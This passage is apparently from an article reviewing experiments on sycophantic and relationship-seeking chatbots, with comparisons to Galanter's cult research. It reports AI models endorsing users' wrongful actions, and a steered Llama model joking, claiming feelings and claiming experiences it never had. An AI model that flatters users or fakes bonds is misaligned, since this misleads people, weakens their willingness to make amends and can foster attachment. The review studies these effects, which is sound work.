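The two groups also differ in how much of a member's life they involve. Galanter distinguished self-help groups from what he called charismatic groups mainly by this. AA's beliefs mostly concern drinking, while the Unification Church had a view on whom its members should marry. Someone who joins AA may lose a few drinking companions, but they don't normally have to see less of their parents. A member who keeps close friends outside the group has other people to turn to, and someone who can tell them if the group is doing them harm.

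Finally, AA promises something that other people can check. A wife can usually tell whether her husband has stopped drinking, whereas only the convert can report that life now has meaning. Galanter and his colleagues found encouraging results in similar groups, including Methadone Anonymous, a twelve-step group for people on methadone treatment. Members who felt closer to the others had made more progress in cutting down on other drugs. But surveys like this are weak evidence that closeness itself helps people recover, because they miss people who relapsed and stopped coming, and because members who are doing well may feel closer to the group as a result.

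None of these differences would show up in a questionnaire about how close members feel to one another. The doctors in AA whom Galanter studied reported closeness similar to that of Moon's followers, so strong bonding alone does not show that a group is harmful.

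## A three-week trial of AI that agrees with its users

Galanter could not tell how much the affection at Moon's workshops mattered, because every guest received it. This problem is much easier to avoid with AI, because researchers can give some people an assistant that takes their side and others the same assistant without the affirmation, then compare the two groups.

### One conversation about a quarrel

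Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what their users had done or planned to do. In a set of 3,027 requests for personal advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was on average 48 percentage points higher. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

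The 48-point gap depends on which replies are counted. The researchers excluded replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action, which kept fewer than 900 of the 3,027 for a typical model. When they counted the other replies too, the models still endorsed the action much more often than people did.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from Reddit in which readers had blamed the poster, and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own, such as one about leaving somebody out, and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. As Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper, the AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable,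 justified, and morally acceptable" or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

People who talked to the agreeing version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. In the imagined disputes, participants wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one.

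A reply in the style of a close friend affected these judgements about as much as a machine-like one. Participants who believed that a person had written the reply trusted it more, but it did not sway them more. Guests at Camp K got praise and friendliness together, so nobody could tell which of the two affected them. In these experiments, the reply's verdict influenced participants' judgements but its friendliness did not, at least after a single reply.

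The evidence on dependence is much thinner than the paper's title suggests. Cheng and colleagues asked people how likely they were to use the model again for similar questions and how much they trusted it. In the live conversations, the agreeing version scored 13% higher on the first question and 8 or 9% higher on trust. This shows that people liked it, but people can want to use a model again without depending on it, and one conversation could hardly make anyone emotionally dependent.

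Cheng and colleagues compared agreeing replies with disapproving ones, so the one-point difference in feeling right could come from the agreement, the disapproval or both. They acknowledge that they had no neutral version and explain that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

### Three versions of one model

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng, ran five studies with a total of 3,075 American adults between January and April 2026. All five used the same GPT-4o model.

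The agreeing version needed only a set of standing instructions. The neutral version needed two steps, because GPT-4o tends to agree with people even without being told to. The model first wrote a reply without any instructions about taking sides, and a language model then removed any validating language. The challenging version had the same instructions as the neutral one, plus a hidden exchange in which the user seemed to ask for criticism of their reasoning.

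Suppose a man writes that he has stopped answering a friend who owes him money. The agreeing version might tell him he is right to protect himself. The neutral one might set out his options, and the challenging one might ask how he knows the friend doesn't intend to pay.

In the three-week trial, people with the agreeing AI felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging AI, but not significantly more certain than people with the neutral one. The agreeing and neutral versions differ mainly in affirmation, so a difference between their users would probably be due to the affirmation. The difference between the agreeing and challenging groups could also come from the challenging AI's criticism.

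The researchers also ran an experiment in which 1,099 people discussed a conflict with an AI once. Those who got the agreeing version blamed the other person no more than those who got the neutral version, and they were no worse at seeing the other side. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the disapproval. However, the two experiments measured slightly different things, since a person can feel more in the right without blaming anyone else more. The agreeing AI also gave more self-focused advice than the other versions did, even if one conversation was too little to change how people saw the conflict.

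The neutral version is less affirming than the assistants people normally use. It withholds validation even when a user deserves it, so the comparison measures the overall effect of validation and cannot show whether undeserved validation does more harm than deserved validation.

Three short studies came before the three-week trial. In the first, people said what kinds of support they look for from an AI and from someone close to them, and associated comfort and reassurance mostly with friends and family. In the second, a single conversation with the agreeing AI gave people more comfort and reassurance than one with the neutral AI. In the third, 592 people talked to one of the two versions about a personal problem and then thought about the person they would normally have gone to. Those who had used the agreeing AI expected that making this person understand would take more effort, though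 they had not actually tried.

### Twelve conversations in three weeks

For the main trial, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to the agreeing AI, the neutral AI, the challenging AI or no AI. The sample matched the US population on age, gender and ethnicity. People in the three AI groups had four conversations of at least seven turns every week for three weeks. They chose their topics from 16 prompts about decisions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The group with no AI only answered the surveys at the start and end. About 84% of the AI users completed all 12 conversations, and dropout rates were similar across the three versions.

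At first, people preferred to get personal advice from friends and family rather than the AI. Over the three weeks, this preference weakened among people who used the agreeing AI, until they were nearly as likely to turn to it as to someone close to them. The effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.19).

They were also less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral AI, averaging 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale.

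People who used the agreeing AI did not spend less time with others (d = −0.03). They felt just as well understood by the people in their lives, and their intellectual humility did not change. The agreeing AI had no clear effect on whether people rated themselves above others they knew. Its users' mood was no better or worse than that of people who used the other two versions.

Katherine Atwell, who studies AI sycophancy, said in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that she saw "a huge risk" of people defaulting to chatbots instead of talking to others. Participants in this trial grew more willing to ask the AI for advice, but they saw other people as much as before. The agreeing AI made them feel understood, but at least within three weeks, they didn't get the benefits that usually come from feeling understood by another person.

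The effects were no stronger in people with weak social networks. This seems to conflict with Galanter's finding that the guests who joined the Unification Church had weaker ties to people outside it. But Galanter was studying who would give up their old life for the group, and the trial required far less of its participants. Someone with many friends could easily come to like an agreeable chatbot without ever considering giving up those friends for it.

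The trial was also too small to settle the question. Roughly 340 people in each group was enough to detect an effect of this size overall. But by a rough calculation, the trial would probably have missed the difference even if the effect had been three times as strong in the less connected half of the participants as in the other half.

### Why people were less satisfied

The researchers compared how well participants felt understood by the AI and by the people in their lives. The people scored 0.56 points higher than the neutral AI, but only 0.13 points higher than the agreeing AI. Participants felt no less understood by other people than before, so the gap was smaller mainly because the agreeing AI scored higher.

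The researchers then used a mediation analysis to test whether the smaller gap could explain the lower satisfaction. About 41% of the 0.19-point difference in satisfaction, or 0.08 points, went along with the gap, and the remainder was small enough to be due to chance. How well people felt understood by the AI did not explain the difference by itself, but how close the AI came to the people they knew in this respect helped explain it.

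A woman might be content with a husband who listens to about half of what she says. After three weeks with a chatbot that responds to all of it, she may find him a little disappointing, although he has not changed and she spends as many evenings with him as before.

This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not prove it. The researchers randomly assigned which AI each person used, but they could not randomly assign the size of each person's gap. Part of the gap is how well a person feels understood by others, which is close to what the satisfaction question measures. Someone who fell out with his sister that week would probably give lower ratings on both, whichever AI he used. Both groups also used AI, so their satisfaction scores alone don't show whether the agreeing version lowered satisfaction or the neutral version raised it.

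Given the topics, another explanation is that people who keep discussing their conflicts with an AI that takes their side may come to think worse of the others involved. The experiment with 1,099 people counts against this, because the agreeing AI did not make them blame the other person more. But they each had only one conversation, and resentment could take longer to build up.

### Which version people choose

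In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, in random order and without labels, and picked the one they most wanted to continue with. Most (54.6%) picked the agreeing version, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging version tended to find its advice the most objective.

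Nearly half of the participants chose one of the other two, so the preference for agreement is far from universal. They also had only three turns with each version, so they could notice its manner but could hardly tell whether its advice was good.

Other experiments have had similar results. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes one by Braden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or a popular model with its ordinary settings. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who got the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking more fully. The ordinary model had much the same effects as the validating one, so these effects are not limited to chatbots that researchers set up to take the user's side.

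People also prefer AI that agrees with them about politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, people enjoyed the agreeing chatbots because they felt validated, and the researchers concluded that people often didn't notice the sycophancy.

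Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that participants called the agreeing AI "objective", "fair" or "honest" in writing about as often as they did the disapproving one. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, the agreeing reply had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a warning helps people resist sycophancy. All 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict with an agreeing AI, and some saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. Those who saw the banner trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it again. But they felt just as well understood, and the banner did not reliably make them less sure that they were right or more willing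 to reconcile. The anthropologist at Camp K was also not protected by recognising the flattery.

A warning might still help a little. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter. The data are compatible with the strongest warning, which also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being, reducing how right people felt by up to 0.20 standard deviations.

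### Small effects in a short trial

In a randomly chosen pair of one person from the agreeing group and one from the neutral group, the person with the agreeing AI would be less satisfied with their social life about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues argue that such small effects could add up across the hundreds of millions of people who use AI. That is possible only if the effects last, and three weeks is too short to tell whether they grow, level off or fade.

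The result on satisfaction could also be due to chance. The researchers planned the measure in advance, but only as an exploratory outcome, not one of their four main ones. If the agreeing and neutral versions had the same effect, a difference this large would turn up about once in 45 trials, after a correction for comparing several groups. The trial also measured many other outcomes, and the more outcomes researchers look at, the more likely at least one is to differ by chance. Confirming the result would take a second trial with satisfaction as a main outcome.

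The evidence for a change in where people would go for advice is stronger, because this was one of the four main outcomes. It was also the only one that clearly changed. The weekly question asked about the chatbot each participant was using, so people may have come to like that chatbot more without liking AI in general any more than before.

The prompts probably made the effects larger than they would be for most users. The researchers chose situations in which agreement might be a mistake, and people discussed one of them four times a week. Somebody who mainly uses ChatGPT for recipes and occasionally complains about their boss would get much less validation, and less of it would be unwise.

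The trial may understate the effects on heavy users, some of whom talk to an assistant about their feelings every day for far longer than three weeks. The AI in the trial also had no memory between sessions. Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model. An assistant with a memory of someone's history might therefore agree with them more, and its agreement might mean more to them. However, memory mostly made no difference in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

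The trial also provides little evidence about dependence. Participants earned a bonus for completing all 12 sessions, so their return does not show that they wanted to come back, let alone that they needed to. None of the main outcomes measured whether they would miss the AI or find it hard to stop using it. Their lower satisfaction with other people is more relevant to capture than to dependence, since outside relationships could weaken if they come to seem less rewarding. After three weeks, though, participants were still seeing their friends as often as before.

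## A four-week trial of AI that seeks a relationship

Kirk and colleagues, at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), studied whether people miss an AI after talking to it for weeks, and whether they miss a warmer AI more. In a trial between April and June 2025, they varied how hard the AI tried to bond with its users, but not whether it agreed with them. Nobody compared affectionate and reserved hosts at Moon's workshops, but this trial is close to that comparison.

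A relationship-seeking AI acts as if it wants a bond. In this trial it joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences it had never had, told users more about itself over time and showed that it was invested in them.

### Five doses of warmth

Kirk and colleagues made the AI friendlier with a steering vector, which acts on the model's internal calculations. Telling the AI to be friendly would have been simplest, but it is hard to ask for exactly half as much friendliness, and a user who finds the friendliness irritating can ask the AI to stop.

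A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of layers before it produces the next word. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Adding it to the activations at one layer pushes the model's replies in a particular direction:

new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

To find a vector for relationship-seeking, the researchers gathered more than 10,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the model favour the relationship-seeking replies.

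The multiplier λ sets the dose. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 on Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download and modify. At 0 the model behaves as usual, and negative doses make it colder and more formal. If a woman writes that she has had a bad day, the model at −1 might list ways to manage stress. At 1 it might say that it has days like that too and has been thinking about her.

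In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the model at different doses (λ). It seemed steadily warmer as λ rose, and its replies stayed coherent between −1 and 1. The researchers had also tried doses of −1.5 and 1.5, but left them out of the main trial because the replies showed signs of getting worse.

### Who talked to it, and about what

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who were to talk to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five doses throughout, with about 400 people at each dose. They also randomly assigned whether each person would discuss emotional topics, such as health and relationships, or debate British government policy, and whether the AI would have notes on their earlier chats. About nine in ten of those who started were still taking part at the end.

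A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered another survey about a month later. Comparing the two groups gives some idea of what repeated conversations add, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or twenty.

Most of the main results compare the two warm doses with the two cold ones and leave out the ordinary model in between. The difference between a warm assistant and an ordinary one is therefore probably smaller than these results suggest.

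### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues borrowed their main idea from research on addiction. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review their 1993 theory and argue that the brain's dopamine systems produce "wanting", the pull towards a drug or another reward, but not "liking", the pleasure of having it. Drug use makes these systems more sensitive for a long time in some people, who then want the drug more without enjoying it more.

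*Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* points out that wanting and liking normally go together. Addiction is the best-known exception. If a smoker craves cigarettes more than ever but hardly enjoys them any more, something other than enjoyment is keeping him smoking. This is why a growing gap between wanting and liking is a warning sign of dependence.

The gap between liking and wanting is difficult to measure. The researchers measured liking by asking participants after each conversation to rate how engaging and likeable they found the AI, from 0 to 100. They measured wanting mainly by separation distress. Each Friday, participants said how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week."

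That is quite different from wanting in Robinson and Berridge's sense, which people need not be aware of, according to *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder*. People can be sad that a holiday is over without craving another, and a smoker can crave a cigarette without being sad.

### What changed over the month

In the first session, people rated the warm AI 11 points more engaging than the cold one. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points. Ratings of the warm AI fell by roughly three points over the month, while ratings of the cold AI rose by slightly more.

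Participants found the warm AI no more helpful than the cold one, either at the start or later. Companies usually collect ratings for training from single chats. A company that compared the two AIs this way would have greatly overestimated how much more engaging users would find the warm one a month later.

Averaged over the four weeks, separation distress was 6 points higher with the warm AI than with the cold one. It also rose by about 6 points between the first week and the last. Most of this rise happened regardless of which AI people had. Warmth added a little under 3 points to the rise over the month, an effect that only just reached statistical significance.

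People also felt less and less understood over time. This decline was faster with the warm AI too, but its users still felt much better understood than users of the cold one. The gap was about nine points in the final week, by a rough calculation. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, by contrast, people felt increasingly understood by the agreeing AI over three weeks. Perhaps agreement keeps people feeling understood for longer than friendliness does, but this is a guess, because the two trials used different models and questions.

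People who talked about their own lives scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who debated policy, while warmth added only 2.7 points. Reliance meant wishing they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions and having used its information or advice that week. Part of the gap comes from how reliance was measured, since people who debated policy received little advice to act on. But the gap also grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the last, which is harder to explain that way.

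Memory made little difference. But among people whose AI kept no notes on them, those with a warm AI were 13 points more inclined to think it remembered their earlier conversations.

### A moderate dose worked best

The effects in this trial peaked at a dose of 0.5, whereas with most addictive drugs a larger dose makes dependence more likely. People found the 0.5 version the most engaging, grew most attached to it, were most inclined to call it a friend and were most interested in AI companionship afterwards. All of these measures were lower at a dose of 1.

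Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. An AI that claims a childhood, or says it has missed someone, may remind people that it could have had neither experience. The replies at 1 were still coherent, so garbled text is an unlikely explanation.

The trial suggests that, at least for software, more affection does not draw people in further, contrary to what the term "love bombing" implies. An ordinary friendly assistant is therefore more of a concern than an absurdly devoted one, which users can easily spot and many seem not to like much.

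### Who said goodbye

People do not always report their feelings accurately, so the researchers also measured behaviour. When participants had finished everything else, they could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI or leave. Of those who had talked to it for a month, 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% of those who had only one session. Those who said goodbye had reported more separation distress, averaging 66 points compared with 36 for those who left.

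This could reflect a bond or just good manners, since most people would feel ruder leaving without a word after twenty conversations than after one. Overall, the warm AI did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold one. The moderately warm version had the highest rate, but the coldest version also got many. The researchers suspect some people were curious how such a formal system would respond.

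Participants' feelings after saying goodbye to the AI are more reassuring than the 44% figure. At every dose except the coldest, around 60% or more of those who said goodbye felt better afterwards, and no more than 3.5% felt worse. At the coldest dose, 16% felt worse. If many participants had been dependent on the AI, parting from it should have hurt more of them. The parting was also easier than on some companion apps, which try to stop users from leaving.

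Some people may have said goodbye out of consideration for the AI. After a month with a warm version, participants were 11 points more inclined to say that AI assistants seem conscious. They were also 5 points more inclined to believe that assistants really are conscious and have feelings, although most still doubted it. A single session did not strengthen this belief a month later.

### How many people wanted it more and liked it less

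Kirk and colleagues checked whether the same people both liked the AI less and wanted it more, which the averages cannot show. They drew two trend lines for each participant, one for liking and one for separation distress, and sorted people by whether each line went up or down.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Distress rose** | 45% | 23% |
| **Distress fell** | 13% | 19% |

The researchers regard the 23% in the top right as showing signs that dependency is forming. The method has no middle category for people who hardly changed, which may help explain why that share seems high for a month of short chats with a chatbot. A woman whose liking fell from 71 to 70 while her sadness rose from 30 to 31 would fall into the dependency group.

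If nobody had really changed and all the lines sloped up or down by chance, each box would contain about a quarter of the participants, so noise alone could produce a dependency group slightly larger than the real one. A fairer calculation accounts for distress rising in 68% of people and liking falling in 42%. If the two were unrelated, 68% of that 42%, or nearly 29% of participants, would be in the dependency group. The real figure is lower because liking and distress tended to move together, as they do with most things people enjoy.

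The 23% is therefore no evidence that wanting the AI had become separate from liking it. The comparison between versions of the AI is better evidence, because noise should affect users of every version equally. The dependency pattern was more common among people who discussed emotional topics with a warm AI than among those who debated policy with a cold one, with one extra case for every 11 or 12 people (the figure varies slightly between versions of the paper).

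The published figures imply that roughly 26% of the first group and 18% of the second showed the pattern. So most of the people who showed it with the warm AI would probably also have shown it after a month of discussing policy with an impersonal AI.

It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from wanting. On average, liking fell with the warm AI and rose with the cold one, while distress rose with both. With distress rising anyway, the fall in liking alone would move people into the dependency group. Suppose a man gets a little sadder each Friday whichever version he talks to. With the cold AI, he starts out unimpressed and grows to like it, so he counts as healthily engaged. With the warm one, he likes it a lot at first and then slightly less, so he counts as becoming dependent, even if he still likes it more at the end than he would have liked the cold one.

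The researchers checked whether the result came only from tiny changes. The gap between the two slopes was clearly larger in the companionship conditions, by about half a standard deviation. This addresses the concern about people who barely changed but not the concern about the man, because the gap widens just as much when liking falls as when distress rises. The analysis was also exploratory. The paper calls its estimate a "number needed to harm", a term from medicine, although the profile includes no harm.

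### Sadness at an ending

The rise in distress came mostly in the final week. In the first three weeks, the Friday question was about a weekend's break from the AI. In the fourth, the same question was about losing it for good, so it is unsurprising that people were more distressed.

Some participants may have been as sad about the study ending as about losing the AI. More than nine in ten said they had enjoyed taking part, and the study had given them something to do every weekday for a month. This would help explain why distress also rose among people with the cold versions of the AI.

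Even sadness about the AI itself doesn't necessarily mean dependence. A Harvard article on the work of Julian De Freitas, who studies AI companions, lists separation distress as one of four ordinary signs of attachment. The others are wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to explore the world.

De Freitas argues that people who use AI companions show all four. His evidence includes a study of 14 Replika users who worked the app into their daily routines, for instance before bed or at lunch. But *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, with colleagues, reviewed 12 studies of bonds with chatbots and robots and found too little evidence to show true attachment or addiction. By their standards, a habit is a problem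 only if people lose control of it, let it crowd out other parts of life, or carry on despite real harm.

The trial measured none of these directly. As the closest measure, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to seek companionship or emotional support from AI in future. After a month, those with the warm AI scored about 6 points higher than those with the cold one, adjusting for their answers at the start, and emotional topics added about 7 points. This suggests that using a friendly AI makes people want more of the same. But these ratings of intention don't show that people formed a habit, let alone one they couldn't break. A better test would have kept the AI available after the payments stopped and counted how many people came back, and how many tried to stay away and failed.

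Some descriptions of the trial go beyond its evidence. The summary of a talk by Anna Gausen of the AI Security Institute, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), describes "addiction-like patterns" in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. The trial's paper notes that severe dependency means continuing despite harm, which it did not find.

### No better and no worse

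The warm AI lifted people's mood slightly more than the cold AI did during conversations, but this advantage shrank over the month. By the end, the warm AI had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and contact with others), either of which might have made up for people growing attached to it. The trial was large enough that an average effect of more than about an eighth of a standard deviation, in either direction, is unlikely.

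The result on social health matters more for the question of capture. Four weeks with a warm AI did not leave people lonelier or more cut off, even if they were sadder to stop. But this is an average, which can hide a few people who were badly affected. One version of the paper reports that lonelier people and heavy users of AI were more susceptible to its influence. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for stronger effects in people with weak social networks and did not find them.

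People who discussed emotional topics with the AI had slightly worse emotional health afterward than those who debated policy with it (−0.09 standard deviations). Compared with the group that had a single session, those who discussed emotions were about the same, while those who debated policy were slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign of a missed benefit rather than direct harm, since people might have spent the time on something more useful. It is unclear why debating policy with a chatbot would improve mental health. The comparison with the single-session group is also weaker evidence than the rest, because participants were not randomly assigned to that group.

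The researchers think the larger risk may be displacement, where heavy use crowds out sleep, exercise or friends. Ten minutes a day could hardly do that, so testing for it requires heavier users and a longer study. RC Trust's *A Structured Survey of Longitudinal Studies on Social AI Companions* (2026) introduces a review of studies that followed people over time, and notes that most research on companions still observes people at only one point in time.

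*Living with AI Companions* (September 2026) did follow users for about a year. It surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and linked sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less contact with other people. The app may have displaced that contact, or people who were drifting away from their friends may have turned to it for company. Without random assignment, it is hard to tell which. Only 439 people answered the second survey, and about a quarter of them had stopped using chatbots altogether, so many active users do manage to quit.

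### Assistants have been getting warmer

Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025. Each one answered the same 100 prompts, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by almost a point a year. Since a single model did all the scoring, the trend depends on how that model rates relationship-seeking.

The typical model from 2025 was about as warm as the trial's AI would have been at a dose of 0.28. The paper describes this as closest to 0.5, the dose with the greatest impact, but it is nearly as close to 0, the ordinary version of Llama, and the margin of error (0.22 to 0.39) is too wide to show which is nearer. If the trend continued, typical assistants would have moved closer to 0.5 by the end of 2026, but the analysis includes no models from that year.

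## Chatbot use and loneliness over weeks and months

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, four weeks with a warm AI left people no lonelier on average. But people who turn to chatbots for company tend to be lonelier than people who don't. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which 90% of students who used a companion chatbot were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. In a survey of Danish high-school students covered by PsyPost, the 39 students (2.4%) who had recently used a chatbot for social or supportive conversations were lonelier and felt less supported than their classmates.

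Studies like these, which measure people only once, can't show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. Chatbots may have made these students lonely, or lonely students may have been more likely to try them. Both could be true, in which case a lonely person might keep turning to a chatbot that makes them lonelier.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI report an experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which made nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic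 use.

In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, voice seemed better than text because people who used it ended up less lonely and less dependent, although this advantage faded among the heaviest users. But the comparison adjusted for how long people had used the chatbot, which partly undoes the random assignment. Whether people type or talk can affect how long they use it, so people who type to ChatGPT for 15 minutes a day may differ from people who talk to it for 15 minutes a day, even if the two groups were alike at the start.

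The revised version, from October 2025, found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, regardless of their assigned condition.

These results don't show that heavy use harms people, because the researchers assigned the type of chatbot and not the amount of use. A participant's boyfriend might move out in the second week, for example. With her evenings suddenly empty, she might talk to ChatGPT more and end the month lonelier than she started it. Her data would look the same as if ChatGPT had made her lonely. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that wouldn't correct for the effect of her boyfriend leaving, because she wasn't lonely then.

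The link between heavy use and dependence is even harder to interpret, because someone who depends on a chatbot will normally use it a lot. The two would go together even if heavy use never made anyone dependent. OpenAI says in its summary that the links with longer daily use are not causal. It adds that people did worse if they tended to get attached in relationships or saw the AI as a friend who could fit into their personal life. At least the tendency to get attached probably predated the trial.

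People also spent little time with the chatbot, averaging a little over five minutes a day. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes, which leaves plenty of time for friends. Researchers could test the effect of heavy use directly by assigning some people to five minutes a day and others to an hour, though the hour might be hard to enforce.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot. By the end, participants were on average a little less lonely but had less contact with other people. Either change might have happened without the chatbot, just as Unification Church recruits who joined at a low point might have felt better without joining.

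The null result suggests that no version of ChatGPT was much better or worse than the others. Because the trial had no group that didn't use ChatGPT, it can't show whether using any version was better than using none. If ChatGPT made everyone slightly lonelier, comparing the nine groups would not reveal it.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned some people to a companion chatbot and others to word games, and found no overall effect of the chatbot on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion four weeks after the study. Daily use of a chatbot could therefore be a habit that involves no emotional bond.

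### What the heaviest users are like

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of emotion in more than 3 million real conversations. It was the companion study to the trial and involved many of the same researchers.

To protect privacy, the researchers had a language model, rather than a person, read the conversations and answer set questions about each one, such as whether the assistant had called the user "honey" or whether the user was seeking support. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who were among the 1,000 heaviest users of that mode on at least one day.

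Most people's conversations were fairly neutral or about practical tasks. Signs of emotion were more common among the power users, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of these signs.

Of these users, 4,076 answered a survey, and the two groups differed little. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority did. They were also slightly more likely to find talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, and to be upset if its voice or personality changed. However, the survey was voluntary and appeared only on the ChatGPT website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey may well have missed some of the most attached users.

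If serious dependence is mostly confined to a small group, it will be hard to detect in trials of this size. If one person in 100 became seriously dependent on a chatbot within a month, that would be about ten people in the trial by Fang and colleagues, or roughly one in each of the nine groups, which would barely change the averages. Among the 400 million people then using ChatGPT every week, the same rate would mean 4 million people.

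Comparing people who chose voice with people who chose text can be misleading. In an earlier sample of about 400,000 conversations, most signs of emotion were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. This may be because people who want to chat about their day prefer to speak, while people who want help with a spreadsheet prefer to type, rather than because talking aloud to an AI draws people into an emotional relationship. When Fang and colleagues assigned the mode at random, it made no significant difference to loneliness or dependence. These are different outcomes from emotional language, so the two findings don't contradict each other, but the trial is much better evidence of how voice affects people.

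### A year of surveys

Asking the same people repeatedly is another way to work out which comes first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots socially in the previous four months and how emotionally isolated they had felt. At any given time, 26% to 30% had used chatbots socially, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

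People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months later.

Folk and Dunn also used a broader measure of how socially connected people felt. On this measure, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

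Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that a person's sense of connection is more stable than their feelings of isolation. It is close to a self-image, so a few months of chatting to an AI would hardly change it. This is reasonable, but the difference could also be due to chance. The study measured isolation with a single question, which makes the result more sensitive to how someone feels that day. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

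The finding that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore the stronger of the two, since it appeared with both measures.

The order of events is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. A man whose marriage is slowly going wrong might ask a chatbot for advice about his wife in March and feel alone by July. The marriage would explain both, even though the chatbot use came first. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, house moves and other major events, and found that these were not followed by more chatbot use, but their questions would have missed a marriage that was getting worse but hadn't ended. They would also count the man as a social user of chatbots just for asking about a life decision, even if he had never wanted a chatbot's company.

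Fewer than half of the participants (979 of 2,149) answered all four surveys. If the people who became most isolated were the most likely to stop answering, the study would have missed some of the worst cases.

Social use of chatbots did not increase on average over the year. This is reassuring, because use should have risen if loneliness and chatbot use strongly reinforced each other in most users. They could still have done so in a few people while others lost interest.

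### People with few close ties

Are people with weak ties to others, like the guests who joined the Unification Church in Galanter's study, also more affected by chatbots?

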